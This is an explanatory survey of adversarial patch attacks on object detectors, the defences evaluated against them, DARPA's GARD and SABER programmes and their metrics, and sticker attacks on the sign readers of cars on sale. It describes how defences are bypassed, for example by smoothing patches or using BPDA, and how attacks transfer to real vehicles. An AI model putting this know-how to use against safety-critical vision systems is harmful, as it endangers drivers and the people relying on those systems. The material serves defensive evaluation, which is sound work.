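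A defence trained on known patches may fail on new ones. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, tried to avoid this by using two properties that they believe all patches share. One is that a patch has little to do with its surroundings. PAD measures this by calculating the mutual information between each small window of the image and its neighbours, which is how much the pixel values in one window reveal about those in the other.

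The other property is that a patch comes from a different source, so its image quality differs from that of the rest of the picture. PAD finds such differences by recompressing the image at several JPEG quality settings and measuring how much each area changes.

PAD combines the two measurements into a heat map, keeps roughly the highest fifth of the values and removes small isolated spots. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network, then outlines every region in the image. If more than half of a region lies in the remaining hot area, PAD blacks out the whole region. PAD does not change the detector and needs no training on patches.

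Jing and colleagues tested PAD on photographs of people with patches digitally pasted in. On Faster R-CNN, one natural-looking patch reduced AP for people from 96% to 48%, and PAD restored it to 83%. *Segment and Complete* (SAC, 2021) uses a network trained to outline patches. SAC had almost no effect against the natural-looking patch but did much better against noise-like patches resembling those in its training data.

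Jing and colleagues report that PAD reduced the attack success rate on APRICOT to 2.27%. They used only the development set, which has 138 photos of six patches, so the figure amounts to about three successful attacks. SAC's rate was 0.1 percentage points lower after training on outlines of APRICOT's patches, but this difference is too small to be meaningful with so few photos.

The figure also counts only false objects of the class the attacker intended, so it leaves out real objects that PAD blacked out. Without any defence, such false objects appeared in just 11% of all APRICOT photos tested on Faster R-CNN. The patches were five years older than PAD, so nobody had designed them to defeat it.

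### Eleven defences on one benchmark

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared PAD with ten other defences. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to produce 94 patches, then pasted each into test photographs to make 94,000 images. Their main measure was AP for detecting people when patches were designed to hide them. The table gives the results for the nine defences without certificates. With no defence, the average AP was 30.7%.

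| Defence | What it uses to find patches | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | A generative model of ordinary images | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Unrelated surroundings and image quality | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | A trained patch detector | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Sharp changes in texture | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Ad-YOLO | A detector with an added patch class | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| SAC | A trained segmentation network | 60.9% | 20.6% |
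| Jedi | Areas of high entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | A diffusion model | 56.2% | 12.0% |

The top three defences have averages within 0.6 points of one another, but NutNet's worst result is clearly better than the others' worst results. NutNet was also among the fastest, while PAD took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for live video. Locating patches accurately was not enough for a defence to do well. NAPGuard's outlines matched the true patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose outlines were only average.

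The nine defences did little against natural-looking patches, such as ones resembling a dog. These patches also did less damage to undefended detectors. One type left the detectors with an average AP of 73.5%, compared with 33.9% for an older, noisier type.

Training on more varied patches helped. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on part of their dataset and tested them on patches including two types left out of training. Against one of those two types, SAC's AP rose from 4.2% to 71.3%, while Ad-YOLO's rose only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

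The ranking changed when the attacks took the defence into account. Of the four defences that rely on patch detection or segmentation, only PAD was largely unaffected, and SAC was easy to bypass. An attacker could evade LGS by making the patch smoother. These attacks weakened NutNet more than DIFFender. Zmask and Jedi remained relatively effective because a patch that avoids the features they detect is also a weaker attack.

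Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through SAM, and DIFFender's to the randomness of its diffusion model. Both properties obfuscate gradients, so an attacker could try BPDA on PAD and expectation over transformation on DIFFender. Until such attacks have failed, the results are weak evidence that either defence is robust.

The comparison also included two certified defences for detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. Against a single patch on the detector YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker's AP was 69.2% and NutNet's was 87.4%. Both figures come from one fixed attack, so they don't measure ObjectSeeker's guarantees, which cover every attack within its assumptions about the size and number of patches. When Jing and colleagues put a patch on almost every person in a picture, ObjectSeeker often did worse than no defence.

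### From pasted patches to printed ones

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 of their patches and took 540 frames with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, in five levels of light and from a wide range of angles. The attacks were weaker at greater distances and in brighter light, and brighter light also helped the defences. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera directly, with AP 30–50% lower than at other angles.

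Defences that had done well on pasted patches generally did well on printed ones too. LGS and NAPGuard, for example, removed the patches effectively. PAD was the exception and did worse than many of the others. It removed the patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches and black them out, so the detector missed them.

Jing and colleagues' own results suggest another reason. PAD's image-quality test works best on a pasted patch, which comes from a different source than the photograph around it. A printed patch photographed in a scene goes through the same lens, sensor and compression as its surroundings. They acknowledge that this weakens the quality test and makes comparing the patch with its surroundings more important.

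Jing and colleagues had also tested printed patches, in 1,100 photos chosen because the attacks worked relatively well in them, and found that PAD beat SAC and Jedi. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because that test did not include LGS, NAPGuard or NutNet. Zheng and colleagues' test averaged only 18 frames per patch, which is too few to rank defences that perform similarly.

A study of aerial cameras matches digital and printed results more clearly, but covers fewer defences. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) considers a driver who puts a patch on the roof of a car to hide it from a traffic camera. The study used 780 training images and 63 test images from one street, and measured the detector's average confidence that each car was there. Detectors usually report an object only if the confidence is above 0.50.

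Randomised smoothing did poorly even against unoptimised patches of random noise. Its average confidence fell from 0.91 on unaltered images to 0.46, and its average precision (AP) was 0.72. It was the only defence with a poor AP on random patches. Wang and colleagues attribute this to smoothing being designed for norm-bounded changes rather than patches. They also consider it impractical for video because it needs thousands of runs per frame.

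PAD had little effect on the adversarial patches. In one picture it hid only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car beneath it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the patches were hard to pick out because they were smooth and the nearby construction sites were cluttered.

ARMOR trains the detector in three stages. The first uses ordinary images. The second uses images in which everything outside the labelled cars is black and each car carries a patch of random noise. The third also includes images with their original backgrounds, because a detector trained only on black backgrounds reports many cars that are not there.

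Against patches made for each trained detector, ARMOR's average confidence was 0.62, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the other methods. The patch used against smoothing and PAD was made for the detector without either defence, so a fully adaptive attack might have lowered their scores further. A different starting point for the attack on ARMOR reduced its confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold.

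Wang and colleagues then printed a patch designed for the undefended detector and stuck it on car roofs. They did not test smoothing or PAD with the printed patch. The table compares average confidence with the digital and printed patches.

| Detector | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Trained on images of the street | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| ARMOR | 0.73 | 0.75 |

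The detectors rank in the same order in both columns, and only the undefended detector's score changed much. The conditions favoured this agreement, because the camera was fixed, nothing covered the patches, and the attacker had optimised them for printing and for changes in angle and light. Also, none of the three detectors relied on traces of digital pasting, whereas PAD partly does.

Wang and colleagues filmed moving toy cars to test motion blur. Under attack, the detectors ranked in the same order as before, with scores of 0.11, 0.23 and 0.59. Without a patch, however, ARMOR's confidence on the blurred cars was only 0.65, compared with 0.92 for the undefended detector and 0.95 for the one trained on images of the street.

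## DARPA's GARD programme and its evaluation of defences

The designers of a defence are usually the first to test it, and later testers often get much worse results. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme in which some teams would design defences and others would test them. DARPA wanted the programme to produce much broader defences than those already available. Hava Siegelmann, the first programme manager, said at the time that DARPA had to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived".

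### The 2019 solicitation

DARPA set out its plan in *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a call for research proposals. It considered most defences too specific because researchers built them to stop particular attacks, and other researchers then found attacks that got round them. Adversarial training was broader because it works against any algorithm that stays within the perturbation budget, but it was slow and protected against changes in only one norm. The field also lacked a theory of why models are vulnerable. DARPA refused to fund work that dealt only with specific attacks.

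GARD had three objectives: a theory of which systems can be defended, general defence algorithms, and a way of testing defences in realistic scenarios. DARPA wanted the tests to show which defence works best in a given situation with the computing power available. It planned 48 months of work in three phases, with the tests getting harder from one phase to the next.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
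|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Sensors | One | Several of the same kind | Different kinds together |
| Attacks introduced | Evasion and poisoning | Black-box attacks, combined attacks, backdoors | White-box attacks |

Academic researchers were already giving attackers white-box access in 2018, so it is surprising that DARPA left this until the last phase.

An organisation could design defences or build the tests, but not both. DARPA expected to fund several teams for theory and defences and one for the testbed. A separate government evaluator would write the scenarios and run the evaluations, including at least one in the physical world in each phase. The scenarios were not to copy any real military system.

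Each team designing defences had to work on still images and at least one of sound and video. A team could add one more type of input, such as text, infrared or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Image datasets had to be at least as large as ImageNet. One of the first sound tasks was to recognise which of 20 people with the same accent was speaking.

Teams could defend against evasion, poisoning or both, and DARPA encouraged them to work on backdoors. It excluded work on data theft, ordinary cybersecurity and robustness to random noise, as well as methods that only detect attacks.

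### DFOM and DIBD

DARPA based its two main metrics on four accuracy figures. N is the accuracy of an undefended model with no attack, and P is its accuracy under attack. B is the accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defence, and M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

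The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the accuracy recovered by the new defence with the accuracy recovered by the baseline:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose an attack reduces a model's accuracy from 90% to 10%. With the baseline defence, accuracy under attack is 40%, and with the new one it is 50%. The new defence has recovered 40 of the 80 lost percentage points, so its DFOM is 0.5. The baseline recovered 30 points, so the DIBD is 40/30, or 1.33.

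The same formulas apply to poisoning. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with yellow stickers to a training set and labels them as speed-limit signs. The trained model may still classify ordinary stop signs correctly, so a tester has to measure accuracy on stop signs with yellow stickers. If that accuracy is 94% after training on clean data, 6% after training on poisoned data and 72% when a defence filters the poisoned data first, the defence recovers 66 of the 88 percentage points lost, and the DFOM is 0.75.

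DARPA set goals for each phase, with the DFOM first and the DIBD second.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 2 | 0.95 and 3 |
| Sound | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |
| Video | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |

The DIBD is the new defence's DFOM divided by the baseline's, which is (B − P)/(N − P). In the example, the baseline's DFOM is 30/80, or 0.375, and the new defence's is 0.5, so the DIBD is 1.33. A defence that recovers all the lost accuracy has a DFOM of 1, so its DIBD in this example would be 2.67, which is below the final image goal of 3.

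The DIBD goals can therefore be met only if the baseline is weak, unless a defence makes a model more accurate under attack than the undefended model is when not attacked. A DIBD above 3 requires a baseline that recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, and a DIBD above 100 requires one that recovers less than 1%. With N at 90% and P at 10%, a DIBD above 100 would require accuracy with the baseline to be below 10.8%. Very weak baselines may have been a fair assumption for sound in 2019, since DARPA knew of no published defences against physical audio attacks.

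The assumption was less reasonable for images, for which DARPA suggested the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues as a baseline. Their CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training, and 45.8% under attack after adversarial training. If the attack reduces an undefended network to zero accuracy, this baseline has a DFOM of 0.48, so a perfect defence would have a DIBD of only 2.1. MeanSparse, with 75.3% robust accuracy in 2024, would have a DFOM of 0.79 and a DIBD of 1.6. These figures are rough because different attacks produced the two robust accuracies and GARD used harder data than CIFAR-10. Still, they suggest that the last image goal was out of reach for the kind of attack researchers had studied most.

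It is also unclear what share of the random samples of test inputs had to meet the targets. Scores vary between samples, and DARPA wrote that the targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of the results. Read literally, this wording lets a defence pass if only the best tenth of samples reach the target. DARPA may have meant that nine samples in ten had to reach it, which is much harder.

Neither formula includes the defended model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. DARPA treated the two metrics as a starting point and also planned to consider computation, energy use, false alarms and the attacker's knowledge.

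### Testing only against published attacks

GARD used only published attacks. DARPA told teams that developing new attacks for their research was out of scope, though it was willing to negotiate if too few attacks existed. The government would choose a set of attacks at the start and revise it before each evaluation. The testbed team would add others as researchers published them. Defence teams would learn the scenarios well in advance.

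A defence scores highly under these rules by withstanding a fixed list of known attacks. DARPA had criticised earlier defences for failing outside the conditions they were designed for, but a fixed list is a poor test of whether a defence works outside those conditions. KataGo's developers, for example, trained it on a known attack, and it still lost to a new one. GARD's evaluations could have found such a weakness only after someone outside the programme had published the attack.

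The rule did not necessarily make the tests weak. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences using only existing techniques, by choosing and combining them to suit each defence. DARPA asked its testbed team to adapt published attacks to each scenario, for example by making them work in the physical world, which is different from adapting them to each defence. How informative the scores are about unknown attacks depends on how much the evaluators also adapted attacks to each defence.

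GARD-funded researchers published adaptive attacks on their own defences, and at least one GARD-funded team later published a new attack, described below.

### Armory, ART and the self-study defences

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) publicly released the programme's tools, built by researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google. Armory, the testbed, lets a researcher run a defence against known attacks in a set scenario, repeat the test exactly and then change the conditions. The release also included APRICOT, the collection of photographed patches.

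Armory takes most of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library of attacks and defences. ART covers evasion, poisoning, and attacks that copy a model or extract information about its training data. IBM had started ART before GARD. Bruce Draper, who took over GARD from Siegelmann shortly before work began, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the programme "made it better" (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*).

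In an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, Draper said that ART is for developers who want to build a robust system, while Armory is for people who test systems, including ones their organisation has bought. He hoped that governments and insurers would also use measurements from such tests. He argued that a regulator cannot sensibly decide how much accuracy to give up for robustness without knowing how vulnerable a system is.

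Google contributed a set of defences that are known to fail. Each uses a common idea, and researchers can practise attacking it and finding the fault. According to DARPA, designers often expect a defence to work against many attacks, then find that it fails when an attack changes slightly. Practising on these flawed defences may be as useful as the software, since a bigger library of attacks would not have helped the designers whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke.

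### Baseline results in simulated driving scenes

The evaluation team also published baseline results for Armory's scenarios. In one scenario, an object detector is tested on simulated driving scenes, each containing a patch that the attacker controls. The table gives results for two sets of 25 scenes, labelled "hallucination" (false detections) and "disappearance" (missed objects). The N, P and B columns show mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over the classes. The last column shows the baseline defence's DFOM, calculated from those three values.

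| Sensors and attack | Test set | N | P | B | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, Robust DPatch | Hallucination | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Camera, Robust DPatch | Disappearance | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.42 | −1.91 |
| Camera, Adversarial Patch | Hallucination | 0.74 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Camera, Adversarial Patch | Disappearance | 0.74 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Camera and depth, Adversarial Patch | Hallucination | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.26 |
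| Camera and depth, Adversarial Patch | Disappearance | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.48 |

The baseline defences were weak. In three of the four cases with a result, the defended detector did worse under attack than the undefended one. For the camera alone, the defence was JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from the image. On the disappearance set, it lowered mAP from 0.74 to 0.56 before any attack, a bigger loss than the Robust DPatch attack caused on the undefended detector.

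The DIBD is misleading when the baseline defence is harmful, as in the second row, where B − P is −0.21. A new defence that raised mAP from 0.63 to 0.70 would have a DIBD of −0.33, while one that lowered it to 0.21 would have a DIBD of 2. The second defence would still fail the DFOM goal, but the DIBD alone would wrongly rank it above the first.

The DFOM is unreliable when the attack is weak. On the hallucination set, Robust DPatch lowered the undefended camera-and-depth detector's mAP only from 0.78 to 0.77. The defended detector scored 0.81 under the same attack, which gives a DFOM of 4. But the defended detector also scored higher than the undefended one without an attack, 0.82 against 0.78, so the DFOM of 4 is almost no evidence of robustness.

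The Adversarial Patch attack reduced the camera-only detector's mean average precision (mAP) to almost zero and made it report about 100 false objects per image. The detector with a depth sensor did better, even though the attacker could also alter the depth readings by up to three metres. However, the attack settings differed, so the depth sensor may not explain the whole difference.

The two blank results are for the strongest attack on the camera-only detector with JPEG compression. The evaluation team left them out because gradients could not pass through its version of the compression step. BPDA, a way round this problem, had been available since 2018.

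### A GARD team's own results

*Segment and Complete* (SAC), the patch-removal defence from Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland, was a GARD project. Its designers published enough figures to calculate both metrics, and they attacked JPEG compression with BPDA.

An attacker may fool SAC's segmentation network into marking only some of a patch's pixels, so a second step fills the gaps. If the designers expect square patches of certain sizes, this step checks every possible square of those sizes and hides each one that closely matches the marked pixels. This is guaranteed to cover the whole patch if the network's marking is accurate enough. The guarantee is not a certificate, because an attacker may be able to make the marking too inaccurate for it to hold.

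The training method mattered more than the second step, filling the gaps. The designers tested SAC on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, with patches of 100 × 100 pixels and an attacker who knew the defence. Mean average precision (mAP) was 14.4% with no defence and only 18.7% with a network trained on 55,000 attacked images made in advance. When the designers then trained the network on new attacks aimed at the network itself, mAP rose to 40.5%. Filling the gaps raised it to 44.0%. The small gain from the images made in advance is consistent with the trouble that deepfake detectors had after training on a fixed set of attacked images.

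The table compares SAC with two other defences in the same test. Without an attack or defence, mAP was 49.0%.

| Defence | Attack ignores the defence | Attack takes the defence into account |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Adversarial training | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| JPEG compression | 37.2% | 18.0% |
| SAC | 45.0% | 44.0% |

SAC did slightly worse in the second column than in the first, with a DFOM of 0.86 rather than 0.88. Its DIBD, with JPEG compression as the baseline, still rose from 1.3 to 8.2 because the stronger attack defeated the baseline. A DIBD therefore means little unless the testers attacked the baseline as hard as the new defence, and even then a high value may only show that the baseline was poor.

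The designers tested three patch sizes on COCO and three on xView, a set of overhead images. With adversarial training as the baseline and attacks that took the defence into account, the results in *Segment and Complete* work out to a DFOM of 0.75 to 0.86 and a DIBD of 4.3 to 10.6. SAC would have met the Phase 2 image goals and the final DIBD goal, but not the final DFOM goal of 0.95. These are average results from the designers' own tests, not official GARD scores. The baseline may also have been weaker than it could have been, because adversarial training took so much computation that the designers ran it for only ten passes through the data.

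SAC's designers also tested whether it generalised. They trained it on square patches, but it still worked well on circles, triangles and other shapes of the same area. It also kept more than 40% mAP on COCO against two attack algorithms that they had not used in training. This was a fairly easy test, because both algorithms use gradients to optimise a patch, as the training attack did. SAC's high DFOM poorly predicted its performance against the natural-looking patches that got past it in later tests.

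### Pasted and rendered patches

GARD's seventh evaluation used the CARLA driving simulator but added patches digitally to the finished images. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) recreated 20 of the evaluation's scenes and put the patches inside the simulator, so that light, weather and nearby objects affected how they looked. Intel led this work, which GARD partly funded.

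The undefended detector had an AP of 43.3% with a harmless picture in the patch area. A patch that the researchers designed without using the simulator's rendering lowered AP only to 38.7%, even though they could use any pattern. They then rendered the patch in the simulator at every step of the attack and calculated the loss from the result. Because the simulator does not provide gradients, they used BPDA, taking the gradient from a simple formula for how a flat picture looks from an angle. This reduced AP to 0%, and to 4.2% even when no pixel value in the patch could change by more than 8/255.

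A defence could therefore look good in a rendered scene simply because the patches were designed for pasting. Pasting can also make a patch easier to find, as it may have for PAD.

The researchers saw the same effect with printed images. They attacked six ImageNet photographs with PGD at a budget of 4/255, and the classifier got all six digital versions wrong. It got three right after the researchers printed and photographed the attacked images. When they instead printed and photographed the images at each of the 12 attack steps and used the photographs to guide the next step, the classifier got all six wrong again.

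Six photographs are too few for a reliable success rate, and Xu and colleagues tested no defences. The simulator also let the attacker make hundreds of attempts from the same viewpoint. Someone attacking a real camera would rarely get that many, and the patch would have to keep working as the camera moved.

### The handover to the Pentagon

DARPA planned to end GARD's funding in 2024. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme for that financial year and nothing for 2025. In March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, announced that some of the programme's tools had gone to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the US military. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, he said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both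 physical attacks and noise added to sensor data.

Turek's claim could be true even if every team missed the final goals, because the best available defence may still be weak. No final scores appear to be public. DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, lists the tools but gives no DFOM or DIBD for any defence.

Draper had been more modest than Siegelmann, telling the Open Source Initiative that he did not think any one defence could be perfect forever. He wanted developers everywhere to use ART, so that when a new attack appeared, someone could write a defence and everyone could download it. This approach is much more like antivirus software than the broad defences DARPA asked for in 2019, and it leaves systems exposed until the new defence arrives.

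Draper also said that practice was ahead of theory. Engineers can calculate how much security a longer encryption key provides, but nobody can make a similar calculation for a classifier. Certificates come closest, but each covers only a specified kind and size of change to the input.

Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library* replaces the original Armory software, which the company planned to archive in 2024. A US Army contract has helped to pay for the new library.

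### SABER

In March 2025, DARPA announced a successor in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). Its purpose is instead to find out how well attacks work on real military systems. On the programme's web page, *SABER*, DARPA says that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". Researchers have usually tested such attacks in simulations or closely controlled physical conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that researchers have often had full access to the model and its data.

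Laboratory success rates are weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a moving vehicle seen by several sensors at once in dust or poor light. Those conditions may make a real attacker less successful than a researcher. But a real attacker may also do better by combining methods that researchers usually study separately, so military systems cannot be assumed to be safe.

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) told prospective applicants that SABER plans to build a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The team will combine physical changes, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare such as jamming, but only to make the AI fail, so crashing a computer by ordinary hacking would not count.

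The 24-month plan has two exercises of nine months each. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle tries to cross terrain, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, an autonomous drone with rotors tries to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission, and the red team tries to make it fail. These measures cover the whole system, so a patch that fools the camera does not affect the result if another sensor corrects the mistake.

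Bastian's main metric scores the red team:

R = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each on a standard scale, and the three θ values are weights that add up to 1. For example, if an attack slows a vehicle from 20 km/h to 12 km/h, P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, R is 2.

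The first experiment in each exercise sets a baseline for R, and the team aims to exceed it by 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three. In the example, a 20% improvement means an R of 2.4. The team could achieve this by slowing the vehicle to 7 km/h, or by keeping the speed at 12 km/h and halving the time needed to prepare the attack. A rising score therefore shows that the red team is improving, but does not on its own show that the vehicle is more vulnerable than previously thought. SABER has no equivalent of the DFOM because its purpose is to assess systems rather than defend them.

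In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract to develop physical attacks and evaluation software and take part in field tests. It will work with Scientific Systems Company, which specialises in autonomous systems. The announcement contained no test results. Bastian's plan also includes a classified part, so DARPA may never publish some of the findings.

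## Attacks on traffic-sign recognition in cars on sale

SABER's field tests on military vehicles are still to come, but researchers have already tried adversarial road signs on cars that anyone can buy. The idea became widely known in 2017, when *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) showed that a few black and white stickers on a stop sign could make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit.

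### The stop-sign stickers

Eykholt and colleagues optimised one pattern over many pictures of the sign, some digitally altered, as in expectation over transformation, and others real photographs taken from different places and in different light. They also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

To decide where the stickers should go, they first let the pattern cover the whole sign but penalised the total amount of change. This concentrated the changes where the classifier was easiest to fool. They then designed stickers for only those areas, shaped like graffiti so that passers-by would ignore them.

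The researchers had built both target classifiers and had full access to them. LISA-CNN is a small network that recognises 17 kinds of American road sign, with 91% accuracy on its test set. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and has 95.7% accuracy. The table shows how often each network gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer, a speed limit of 45 for LISA-CNN and 80 for GTSRB-CNN.

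| Change to the stop sign | Network | Still photographs | Drive-by video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The still photographs came from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet from the sign. For the drive-by test, the researchers fixed a phone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and took every tenth frame of the video. They cropped each frame to the sign by hand and gave it to the classifier, without using any of the car's own systems.

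With less exact crops that still contained most of the sign, the success rate of the abstract stickers fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, but the networks still gave some wrong answer at least 90% of the time.

A car has to detect a sign before it can classify it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, tested two object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's pictures and videos. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as genuine ones. Lu and colleagues suggested that this was partly because detectors draw their boxes imprecisely, so the pattern appears in a different part of the box each time. The classifiers also took images of only 32 × 32 pixels, which may have left the attacker with fewer pixels to change.

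Those stickers were not designed to fool a detector, so the result shows only that they did not transfer to one. Lu and colleagues claimed only that there was no evidence that a physical pattern could fool a detector. Eykholt and colleagues provided such evidence within months by adapting their algorithm to attack YOLO, and the printed patches in APRICOT later fooled three detectors.

Some press accounts gave the impression that the researchers had fooled real cars. SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report* said they "tricked self-driving cars" in 100% of test cases. Digital Trends' *Stickers on street signs can confuse self-driving cars, researchers show* also described the team as confusing a self-driving car. The blog post *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (Schneier on Security, 2017) said the stickers could make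 a car misread a stop sign.

Morris (2017) described the attack accurately in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*. He explained that the researchers had trained their own network and had not used any commercial system, and he quoted their view that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars".

### A test on one production car

Two years later, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, attacked the sign reader in a real car. They worked at Harman International, which supplies electronics to carmakers. They could see only the car's final reading of each sign, so they designed signs to fool their own networks and relied on the attacks transferring to the car's system. They used speed-limit signs because most commercial systems at the time could read only those.

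To make the attack work on the road, the researchers applied new random distortions to the signs at every step of the optimisation. At 32 distortions per step, 3,000 steps cover 96,000. They also restricted the changes to shades of grey, which look like wear or sun damage on a black and white sign.

Before they began, Morgulis and colleagues expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer. Even a rate that low could endanger drivers, because an attacker with access to the same model of car can test many signs in private and put up only one that works. If each sign had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker who made 60 would have a 95% chance that at least one worked. In practice, signs designed on the same network tend to fail together, so the attacker might need more.

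The researchers reported that their signs consistently fooled the car's system in real driving conditions, and they believed they were the first to do this to a commercial system. But other cars use different cameras and software, so a result from one car is weak evidence about the rest.

### Thirty combinations on four vehicle models

Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, presented a broader test at the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). They built attacks from the academic literature on substitute models, then tried them on four commercial vehicle models, using stop signs and speed-limit signs. Some attacks were meant to hide a real sign from the car, and others to make it detect a sign that was not there. Wang said in UC Irvine's announcement (2025) that an attacker would need only free software, a computer with a graphics card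 and a colour printer.

Of the 30 combinations tested, 28 had no effect. Some attacks succeeded every time on one system, but the overall success rate was 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6%.

The exact rate deserves little weight, since two more successes would have doubled it. The average is also a poor guide to the risk for any particular driver. A printed sticker could reliably fool the sign reader in the affected vehicle, while the same kind of attack did nothing on most of the other combinations. An attack's success on academic models is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will work on a given car.

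UC Irvine's announcement began with the claim that stickers "can confuse self-driving vehicles". The version on its computer science school's website left out the overall success rate and the number of failures. It also called the study the first such demonstration, although Morgulis and colleagues had claimed one in 2019. A co-author's comments mentioned Waymo's driverless taxis, but the study tested top-selling consumer brands. The exaggeration was milder than in 2017 because this time the researchers tested real cars.

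### Spatial memorisation

Wang's team found that spatial memorisation, a design common in commercial sign readers, may be a major reason for the attacks' low success rate. Once the system detects a sign, it keeps it in memory until the car has passed, even if the model misses the sign in later frames. This also keeps the reading steady when, for example, a lorry briefly blocks the view, and manufacturers probably did not build it as a defence against attackers.

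Earlier papers had mostly measured attack success at the level of the model, such as the share of video frames it gets wrong. Wang's team designed system-level metrics that account for the system's memory of earlier detections. Hiding a sign from such a system requires preventing every detection until the car has passed, while faking a sign requires only one false detection.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the system has n separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds with probability p at each of them, independently of the others. Then

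chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a car has 20 chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign with 90% success at each chance will hide it all 20 times on only 12% of approaches. An attack that fakes a sign with 10% success at each chance will fool the car at least once on 88% of approaches. To succeed on half of all approaches, an attacker needs a success rate at each chance of 96.6% to hide a sign, but only 3.4% to fake one.

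Eykholt and colleagues had instead expected a car to classify some of the frames and take a majority vote, in which case a sticker that made the classifier wrong on most frames would make the car misread the sign. The table compares these two designs and an intermediate one under the same two attacks.

| Detections needed, out of 20 | Hiding, 90% success at each moment | Faking, 10% success at each moment |
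|---|---|---|
| One | 12% | 88% |
| Three | 68% | 32% |
| Eleven (a majority) | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

A manufacturer can make fake signs less effective by requiring more detections before the system accepts a sign, but this makes real signs easier to hide. Making the model harder to fool would reduce the risk from both attacks, as would removing the sticker from the image, which many patch defences for object detectors try to do.

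Assuming independence is a simplification, because successive frames show the same sticker in much the same light, so successes and failures each tend to cluster. At the extreme, an attack with 90% success at each moment might work throughout nine approaches out of ten and fail throughout the tenth. It would then hide the sign on 90% of approaches, rather than the 12% calculated by assuming independence. Similarly, a fake sign with 10% success at each moment might work on only 10% of approaches. If successes cluster to some extent, the true rates lie between these figures and those in the first row of the table.

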